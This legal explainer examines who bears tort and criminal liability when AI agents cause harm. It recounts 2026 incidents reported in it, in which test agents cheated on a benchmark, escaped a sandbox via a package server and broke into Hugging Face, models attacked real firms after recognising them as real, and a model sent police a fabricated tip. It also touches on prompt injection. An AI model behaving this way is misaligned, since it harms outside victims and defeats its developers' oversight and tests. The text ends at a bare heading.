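# Who is legally responsible when an AI agent does wrong: tort and criminal law

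## How tort and criminal law assign responsibility, and why AI agents are a hard case

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment account. A person sets the task, and the agent decides which pages to open, which programs to run and what to try when something fails. Sometimes it intrudes on someone else's property in the process. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) mentions a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Nobody can sue or prosecute software, so courts have to find a person or company to hold responsible for what it did.

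Tort law and criminal law assign most legal responsibility for wrongdoing. Tort law covers wrongs between private parties, and a successful claim usually leads to a payment to whoever was harmed. Criminal law covers wrongs that the state prosecutes and punishes. The same act can fall under both. Someone who smashes a shop window may have to pay the shopkeeper and may also be prosecuted, in separate proceedings with separate rules.

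In agency law, a separate field from tort and criminal law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Calling an AI system an agent does not by itself bring it under agency law, and whether the field's rules apply to AI agents is disputed.

### What tort law and criminal law are for

Judges built up most of tort law case by case. It covers careless injury, deceit, defamation, trespass to land and goods, and harm from defective products. *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these protections do not depend on any earlier dealings between the parties. This matters for AI agents because the people they harm may have no contract with the companies involved. The injured party starts the case and must prove that every element of the tort is more likely than not, a standard called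 the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, a preponderance of the evidence.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing in 1881, thought the real purpose of tort law was to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter others from creating dangers. He thought compensation was a poor explanation because lawsuits are a very expensive way of delivering money, and they deliver it only to people whose injurer was both at fault and able to pay. Later writers have mostly kept some mix of compensation and deterrence. These aims can justify holding different defendants liable, since the one with the money to compensate the victim may not be the one who could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

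Criminal law exists to punish. Because punishment can mean prison, society mostly reserves it for people who deliberately did something forbidden, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practicing lawyers. A prosecutor generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, beyond a reasonable doubt. If jurors think it 70% likely that an engineer knew of a danger, they should acquit her of a crime that requires knowledge, but a civil court should find on the same evidence that she knew, because it generally has to decide only whether that is more likely than not.

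### Liability with and without fault

Most tort claims rest on fault, most commonly negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take and thereby harming someone the careless party had a duty to protect. The test is objective, as the leading English case shows. A farmer heard that his haystack might catch fire and tried to reduce the risk, but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbor's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his honest best. Likewise, a company that sincerely tried to keep its AI agent under control can still be liable if a reasonable company would have done more.

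Negligence also depends on foreseeability. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, a duty to guard against a type of harm is likely to arise when a reasonable person could have anticipated it. This test is harder to apply to AI agents because their developers do not program the path to a goal in advance. A particular harm may therefore surprise everyone, even when they should have anticipated harm of that general type.

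Strict liability makes people liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. American courts turned to negligence as the basis of tort in the 19th century, but Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* notes that they kept strict liability for injuries by wild animals kept as pets and for crops damaged by straying livestock. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however secure its cage. Strict liability now also covers abnormally dangerous activities. Vicarious liability is a related rule that makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving on the job. In both cases, the claimant still has to prove that the tiger or the driver caused the injury.

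### The four guilty states of mind

Criminal law grades fault more finely than tort law does. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, which sets out four levels of culpability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted it as a template for state legislatures. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Code's culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of it. New Hampshire's criminal code, for example, uses the same four levels. Congress never adopted a standard set, as the Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* notes, so the level of fault required for a federal crime depends on the wording of the statute.

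In each example below, a technician wipes a server and destroys the only copy of a customer's records.

| Mental state | What the Code requires for a harmful result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | He wipes the server because he wants the records gone |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants the disk space, but he knows the records are there and that no other copy exists |
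| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He suspects the records may be there and does not check |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and fails to notice it | It never crosses his mind, though a label on the machine warns of it |

For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Criminal negligence is therefore much more serious than the ordinary negligence that supports a tort claim. If a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It drops the mental-state requirement only in limited cases, mainly a class of petty offenses it calls violations.

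Much of the trouble with agents comes from the rule that the prosecutor must prove the required mental state for each material element of the offense. For example, a crime might consist of knowingly entering someone else's computer without permission. A manager who knows that an agent is running, but has no idea that it has entered anyone's computer, lacks the mental state for the element that makes the conduct criminal.

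### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Only a legal person can be a defendant, but legal persons are not limited to human beings. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) takes the standard definition from a 1909 book by the scholar John Chipman Gray, in which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Corporations, municipalities and ships all qualify. No court or jurisdiction has recognized an AI system as a legal person, with the possible exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt. English law takes the same position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal body, published a statement on how private law deals with AI harms that nobody intended. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, its reasoning starts from the premise that AI systems have no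 legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

Holding an AI agent itself liable would also be impractical. It cannot pay damages or a fine, or appear in court, as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes. Because it owns nothing, no one could collect on a judgment against it.

Companies have nonetheless tried to blame the machine. An airline told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove a tort.

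Several other states have written into their codes that AI is not a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, after the bill's sponsor revised a first draft that could have excluded humans (who are animals) and corporations (which are arguably inanimate objects). Utah followed in 2024. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as legal rights and obligations, so its ban rules out both for AI. A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator has proposed a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal rights or duties before. Their main effect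 is to stop judges from recognizing any later, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues.

That essay opposes the bans, and its best argument is that if an advanced agent does harm and no human or company was at fault, the victim may have nobody to sue. An agent with legal duties and its own assets could be sued, and it might respond to the threat of losing money and computing power because it needs them for its goals. The counterargument is that a company could use such an agent to avoid liability, much as owners now use a corporation. Also, if a developer or deployer must fund the agent's account before it can compensate anyone, a legislature could get much the same result by requiring that company to carry insurance, without creating a new legal person. A few scholars would even punish AI systems, an idea that Abbott and Sarch (2019) examined and rejected.

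Conduct is a tort only if it breaches a legal duty, and an AI agent has no legal duties because it is not a legal person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* concludes that an agent's behavior cannot, strictly speaking, be tortious. That is a problem for any doctrine that makes one party pay for another's tort.

### The people around an agent

Because the agent itself cannot be held responsible, the remaining candidates are the people and companies around it. The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, such as whether it can send email or spend money. The user gives the agent instructions, and is often the deployer or one of its employees. A developer that tests its own model is also its deployer. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract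 with the developer or the deployer.

In practice "the developer" may be half a dozen firms. One collects the data, another trains the model, and others adapt it, write the software that connects it to tools, and design the interface. The claimant may then be unable to show that any one firm's conduct caused the harm, which Interface calls the "many hands" problem. The problem gets worse when agents hand work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center whom Farrar interviewed, describes one agent splitting a single task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

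Interface would assign responsibility according to who has control, as British law does for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself; the company behind the system is responsible instead. Interface proposes a five-level scale on which liability shifts from user to developer as an agent needs less supervision. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a car's maker controls nearly everything about how it drives, whereas the deployer of an AI agent still chooses the task and decides which systems the agent can reach.

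### Four kinds of misconduct

Suppose an accounting firm buys an agent from a developer and tells it to check that invoices match payment records. The agent breaks into a supplier's server and corrupts its records, costing the supplier $400,000. Nobody at the firm or the developer asked for this, and the supplier has no contract with either of them.

Small changes to the story produce quite different legal problems. If a partner at the firm had told the agent to break in, the case would be easy in principle, because the partner would have acted with purpose and used the agent as a tool.

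Or the agent might have stayed within its task and made a mistake, such as paying the same invoice twice. In a roughly similar real case, OpenAI's early agent Operator spent a user's money without authorization, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). Courts have long dealt with clerical errors and faulty software, and prosecutors would seldom take an interest in such mistakes.

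An outsider might also have manipulated the agent through an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the client's bank details to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In this case a human is guilty, but they may be anonymous and abroad, so the victim will turn to the firm and the developer and argue that they should have guarded against the trick.

In the original story, the agent chose a wrongful means to a permitted goal, which is the hardest kind of case. A human bookkeeper who did the same would probably have committed a crime and a tort, and the supplier could try to make the employer pay as well. When an AI agent does it, the conduct still looks deliberate, but no human decided on it. It is not quite a malfunction either, because the freedom to choose the means is much of what the firm was paying for. Some cases don't fit neatly into one kind. An instruction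 to get the figures "whatever it takes", for example, falls somewhere between an innocent request and an order to do wrong.

An AI agent's wrongdoing is hard to prosecute because the *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and the only bodily movements involved are those of people doing lawful things, such as starting the agent. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) therefore expect that prosecutors and courts may struggle to find any person or company culpable when an agent commits the misconduct. In a similar case, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

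The supplier can win its own lawsuit without proving a guilty mind, but it must show that the firm or the developer was careless, that the product was defective, or that some rule makes one of them liable even without carelessness or a defect. The firm will reply that it bought a reputable product and gave it a harmless instruction. The developer will reply that it sold a general-purpose tool and had no say in how the firm set it up. Both replies are arguable, and if a court accepts both, the supplier bears the $400,000 loss.

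## The 2026 incidents and how authorities responded

The accounting firm and its supplier are invented, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, without anyone asking them to. In most of these cases the developer was also the deployer, so it cannot blame a customer for setting the agent up badly. The legal arguments depend mainly on what each company knew beforehand and how it acted on that knowledge.

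### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in on August 26, 2026. METR, an AI evaluation organization, published its own report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research.

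OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. METR estimates that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack.

Under their instructions, the agents could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used another route. So nobody ordered the break-in, and the instructions arguably ruled it out. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers, while METR thinks they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This difference probably has little legal importance, because on both accounts the agents were trying to cheat and no human at OpenAI wanted them to.

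Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. A claimant could argue that anyone who gives a very persistent agent an impossible task should expect it to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI would reply that it did not mean to set impossible tasks and calculated these figures only afterwards.

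OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking activity in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial agents and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the commercial instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

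With those layers gone, OpenAI was relying on isolating the agents in an environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could fetch software from an internal package server, and they used that server to get out.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access |
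| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the server | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| July 4–6 | Crashed the server with heavy traffic | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the server down, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
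| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in the next day, tell Hugging Face and go public on July 21 |

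The entries for late June and early July are probably the most damaging for OpenAI. On June 27, its responders discovered that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Yet when the company repaired the server a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. Tests resumed the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

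OpenAI's best answer is that it responded in July by fixing the flaw it had found, and that the agents then escaped through a different one that nobody knew about. That answer would be strong if liability depended on whether OpenAI could have predicted the particular flaw, but it is weaker if liability depends on whether OpenAI could have predicted another escape, because agents had already reached the internet from the same environment in May.

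OpenAI also knew that models tend to cheat on tests, which it describes as a long-standing problem affecting all current leading models. It learned only after the incident, from reviewing old training records, that such cheating had increased during the training that contributed to it. In some cases the training process had rewarded the cheating.

Press accounts give very different numbers of agents because they count different things. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 used the main message board, which OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. In a human defendant, that would be good evidence of a guilty mind, but none of the humans involved knew the attack was happening.

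The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production worker machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, along with some users' data, and placed some of the private data in public repositories. During the intrusion, they broke into a system that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents. It was a customer of Hugging Face, the main victim, and the two may have had contractual duties to each other. The Modal customer may have had no such relationship with OpenAI.

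METR's report is useful on what the agents did but much less so on what people at OpenAI knew. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their remit did not cover how effective the company's safeguards were or how good its own investigation was, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The right-hand column of the table therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's account. A court would want the internal messages from late June, especially whatever the on-call staff wrote when they decided not to stop the run.

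### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organizations, which it has not named, on July 27, though it had reached only two of them by the time it published. Neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

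The basic failure was simpler than OpenAI's. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret it was supposed to capture. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

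The incidents varied a good deal in seriousness:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It recognized that the system was real in all four runs and did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. During the hour or so that it was available, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
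- An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic was the developer and the deployer, but Irregular is an obvious additional defendant because it built the environments. Anthropic has attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that neither knew about it until the July review. If that is right, the case against them differs from the case against OpenAI, whose staff had seen agents escaping. Anthropic and Irregular apparently failed to check whether the environment was sealed, which can still be negligent. Anthropic has acknowledged that validating the connections in advance and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the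 problem sooner.

Its explanation of the models' behavior changed. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' values, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, after a closer analysis, it had concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that its surroundings were real. It also found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

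That finding is about the model, so it does not show that anyone at Anthropic was reckless in the criminal sense. But Anthropic also said it had described milder forms of the same behavior when it released earlier models. A claimant could use those publications as evidence that the general danger was foreseeable.

The developer and deployer roles were divided differently in a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic was the developer, and the institute was the deployer because it was running the test.

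### The false police tip

On July 18 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, posing as someone who might have information. The model had been carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a site that collects such tips. Anthropic was again both the developer and the deployer.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. Humans had instructed the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but their instructions did not forbid it to submit forms. Unlike the ExploitGym agents, the model may therefore not have broken any explicit instruction, except perhaps the vague one against destructive submissions.

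The tip did little damage. It landed in spam and never reached the unit that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police were angrier about the timing. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the department on October 7. Two days later, Anthropic published a report that also covered unintended actions affecting the White House and other US government agencies. It considered these incidents much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but it turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

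### Meta, Google and PocketOS

Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration during testing let a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google later reported a comparable incident. The Indian Express reports in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model hacked three companies. Meta and Google had each developed the model involved, and the victims were outside businesses.

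In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS was using the agent for its own work, so it was both deployer and victim. The developer's role was split between Cursor, which makes the coding tool, and Anthropic, whose Claude model powered it. PocketOS chose the product and could read the terms before using it, so any claim it has against either company may depend heavily on a contract. Its customers' position is closer to Hugging Face's, since they had no say in the choice of agent.

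### Investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, were the first to respond. They can usually investigate companies and bring civil cases on the public's behalf. By August 3, fifteen Republican attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, as Mack reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). A letter like this makes it much harder for a company to explain later why it deleted relevant messages, though it doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

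Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, August 24, 2026). California opened an investigation in September, and on October 1 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena as part of what Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as a broader probe into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, so these investigations could add details about who knew what in June and July that the published reports leave out.

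Florida has filed a civil suit against OpenAI, separate from its criminal investigation of the company. In September the state asked for an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to do something or stop doing it. The nonprofit LASST has also filed a lawsuit, which involves computer-intrusion laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is looking into OpenAI and other developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from the end of September that the inquiry was likely to escalate. The FTC's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On that view, a company under investigation could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision. The FTC would still have to show that the company's own conduct broke a law it enforces.

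As far as is publicly known, nobody has been criminally charged over any of these incidents. ABC News reported that the FBI had not announced any investigation by September 24, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. That would exclude every company described here, since there is no evidence that any of them intended a break-in. Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader promise to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has opened a congressional investigation, but Congress cannot prosecute anyone.

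The White House holds that liability works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI labs were seeking. President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight, although he announced plans for an AI czar and a task force. Duball reported in early October that he had also laid out a safety framework under which companies regulate themselves. This approach leaves much to the courts, and it will deter careless testing only if victims such as Hugging Face can sue successfully under existing law.

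## Vicarious liability: treating the agent like an employee

If a human bookkeeper at the accounting firm had broken into the supplier's server to match invoices, the supplier could probably have recovered its $400,000 from the firm without showing that the firm did anything wrong. An employer has to pay for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". American criminal law uses a version of it to convict companies.

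Applying the same rule to AI agents would greatly help victims. Hugging Face would not need OpenAI's internal messages from June, because OpenAI's liability would not depend on what anyone there knew. But judges developed the doctrine for human workers, and parts of it are hard to apply to software.

### What the doctrine requires

The usual American statement of the rule is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a non-binding summary of the common law that judges often follow. Under section 2.04, employers are liable for torts that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment". The claimant must therefore show an employment relationship, a tort by the employee, and a sufficient connection between the tort and the job.

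Employment is a type of agency, which under section 1.01 exists only if the principal and the agent both agree to it. Under section 7.07, an agent counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done as well as what it should achieve. Even an unpaid volunteer can count. A plumber who promises a result and chooses his own methods is usually an independent contractor, and his customers are generally not liable for his torts.

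Judged only by how much control the deployer has, an AI agent resembles an employee more closely than many human employees do. The deployer can limit which files it opens, require approval for each payment, read a log of what it did and switch it off. However, the Restatement allows only a "person" to act as an agent, and one of its official comments excludes computer programs from being principals or agents. The comment treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. But it describes this as the position "at present", and it dates from 2006, when no program could plan a break-in. A court could decide that things have changed, but it would be departing from the leading summary of agency law.

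The employee's tort matters because vicarious liability only adds the employer as a defendant. Huberman (2021) explains in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that the employee remains liable, and that an employer that pays the victim typically has a right to recover the money from the employee. With an AI agent, there is no employee for the victim to sue or for the employer to recover the money from.

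### An agent that breaks the rules to finish its task

A company in this position will probably argue, often correctly, that the agent disobeyed its instructions, but this is a weak defense in employment cases.

Courts have long distinguished a "detour" from a "frolic". If a delivery driver leaves his route to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, he is probably on a detour and his employer is still liable. If he takes the van to the coast for the weekend, he is on a frolic and his employer is not liable. Under section 7.07, an employee leaves the scope of employment only by following an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Huberman notes that prohibited conduct can still fall within the scope if it is an improper way of carrying out authorized work. Otherwise, employers could avoid liability by issuing strict rules.

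The ExploitGym agents fit this description fairly well. OpenAI told them to use one specified flaw, but they broke into Hugging Face to pass the test OpenAI had set. If they had been human employees, a court would probably have found that they acted within the scope of their employment. OpenAI could argue that a faked result was worthless to it, so the attack served none of its purposes. But the Restatement's test is what the employee intended, and the agents were trying to complete their assignment. A salesman who lies to meet his quota is still doing his job, even if his employer would prefer honest sales. The accounting firm's agent is an easier case because the firm did want the invoices matched.

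Purpose is an awkward test for software, and some courts have used a different one. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken member of the Coast Guard turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and the ship fell against the drydock, damaging it. Although he was serving nobody's purpose, the court held the government liable because such damage was characteristic of running a ship with a crew that regularly crossed the drydock drunk. The government did not have to foresee what this particular sailor would do. The court added that it would have decided differently if he had damaged property in the street on his way back, since that would have been part of his private life. The Supreme Court of Canada later took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry*, asking whether the employer's enterprise had materially increased the risk of the wrong.

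This legal test would be even worse for the AI companies. When a company tests how well an agent can hack, hacking the wrong target is a very characteristic accident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is less clear-cut, but sending a model to randomly chosen web pages creates an obvious risk that it will submit something it shouldn't.

It is doubtful whether an AI agent can go on a frolic at all. Cheong's *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that the usual signs of one are missing, because software does not get drunk or tired and, except in very unusual cases, does not pursue private interests to the company's detriment. The paper concludes that it is more natural to treat every deviation as within the scope of employment, which would make the provider responsible for all of them.

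*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Yao sorts interactions between people and AI systems into three categories. In pure tool use, a person controls each step. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, but sometimes the AI system gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with one nobody gave it. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself.

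Yao treats drift as a frolic. The user is no longer responsible, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. To identify drift, a court would check the agent's log for a chain of subgoals connecting the harmful step to the user's goal. If the chain is there, the agent has only chosen an unauthorized method. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would count as unauthorized methods, since the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks.

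The log test is a sensible way to organize the evidence, and Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep proper logs. The comparison with a frolic is less convincing. It seems unfair to hold an employer liable for a frolic because the employee was pursuing his own life, but an agent has no life outside the job. The risk of drift comes with using the agent, much as the risk of drunken sailors came with running the ship. Under this rule, a developer testing its own model would also, strangely, escape liability as the user and then incur it as the developer.

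### Software cannot commit the tort

Even if a court accepts that the agent was doing the company's work, respondeat superior applies only if the court can also call the agent's behavior tortious (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025). Strictly speaking, a court cannot do so, because software has no legal duties to breach. The same difficulty arises in English law.

Several scholars have tried to get around this problem. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" human agent, one with too little money to be worth suing. In both cases the principal pays instead of the agent, and no one has to prove that the principal was at fault. Her reasons are mainly practical. The victim cannot take precautions against the system and legal threats cannot influence it, but the person in control can take precautions, buy insurance or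 use the system less.

That is a good argument for making deployers pay, but a weaker account of what respondeat superior already requires. A penniless employee can still commit a tort, even if he can't pay the damages. An AI agent has no money either, but it also has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover it.

Huberman proposes such an extension. A court would judge the machine's outward behavior by the standard of a reasonable person in the same circumstances. Behavior that fell short would count as a tort, and the deployer would be liable if the tort was sufficiently connected to the risks of deploying the machine. The machine would be what he calls a "pure legal agent", able to create liability for its deployer without having legal status of its own. The ordinary rules also require an agent to consent to the relationship and be loyal to the principal,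 but Huberman thinks these requirements are unnecessary for a machine because it has no interests of its own to put ahead of the principal's.

Huberman's best argument is that someone who would be liable for doing a task badly can currently escape liability by having a machine do it. The proposed standard is easy to apply to the accounting firm, since no reasonable bookkeeper breaks into a supplier's server. It would be harder to apply to things no human worker does, such as coordinating an operation among hundreds of copies of oneself. Huberman concedes that the whole approach is controversial, and a judge who thinks the legislature should make changes this large could reasonably refuse to adopt it.

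O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them any rights. They call an entity with this status a "legal actor". The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction for young children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. Their reason for imposing duties on AI is that an agent able to read the law and reason about it can also adjust its behavior to comply. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

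A breach of these duties would count as the tort that vicarious liability requires. For torts that require intent, courts could infer the agent's intent from its behavior, as they already do with people. But the proposal would be a significant change in the law, as the paper acknowledges, and it might conflict with the new statutes against AI personhood. Utah's statute rules out obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court may be unable to recognize even an agent that has duties but no rights.

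*Law-Following AI* mainly argues that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law, especially agents that work for governments, and it treats deployers' liability as a useful addition. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote it, had been more skeptical of liability a few years earlier in *Law-Following AI 4* (2022). O'Keefe accepted that, in theory, an agent trying to benefit its principal should avoid harming others, because the principal would have to pay. In practice, though, a sufficiently intelligent agent might find it easier to conceal the harm. It would also be under less pressure than a human employee, who can be sued personally.

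The objection O'Keefe found most decisive was that an agent can predict its principal's liability only if it can already work out whether an action is illegal, in which case it would be simpler to require the agent not to break the law. Kolt (2026) has related doubts. He thinks agency law describes the problems with AI agents well, such as how much they know that their principals don't, but that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

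The Hugging Face attack gives some support to these doubts. According to METR, the agents recognized that what they were doing was unethical and went ahead, so the prospect of a lawsuit against OpenAI probably would not have stopped them. But these doubts are only about whether vicarious liability can influence the agent. It could still compensate the victim and influence the company, which decides whether to run the test and how closely to watch it.

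In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin consider only the humans' liability, so they do not need to decide whether the agent itself committed a tort. They accept that AI programs act on people's behalf, but current programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. A rule that depends on intention might therefore protect anyone who uses AI to do the work from liability. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who design, deploy and use these systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. When a chatbot defames someone, for example, they think courts should compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist, because recklessness requires a state of mind that the chatbot does not have.

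This is probably the easiest of the proposals to fit into existing law, because the wrongdoer is a person or company that already has legal duties. But it loses much of respondeat superior's appeal to victims. Unless strict liability applies, they must prove that the company was careless, for instance in supervising the agent.

### One agent, several principals

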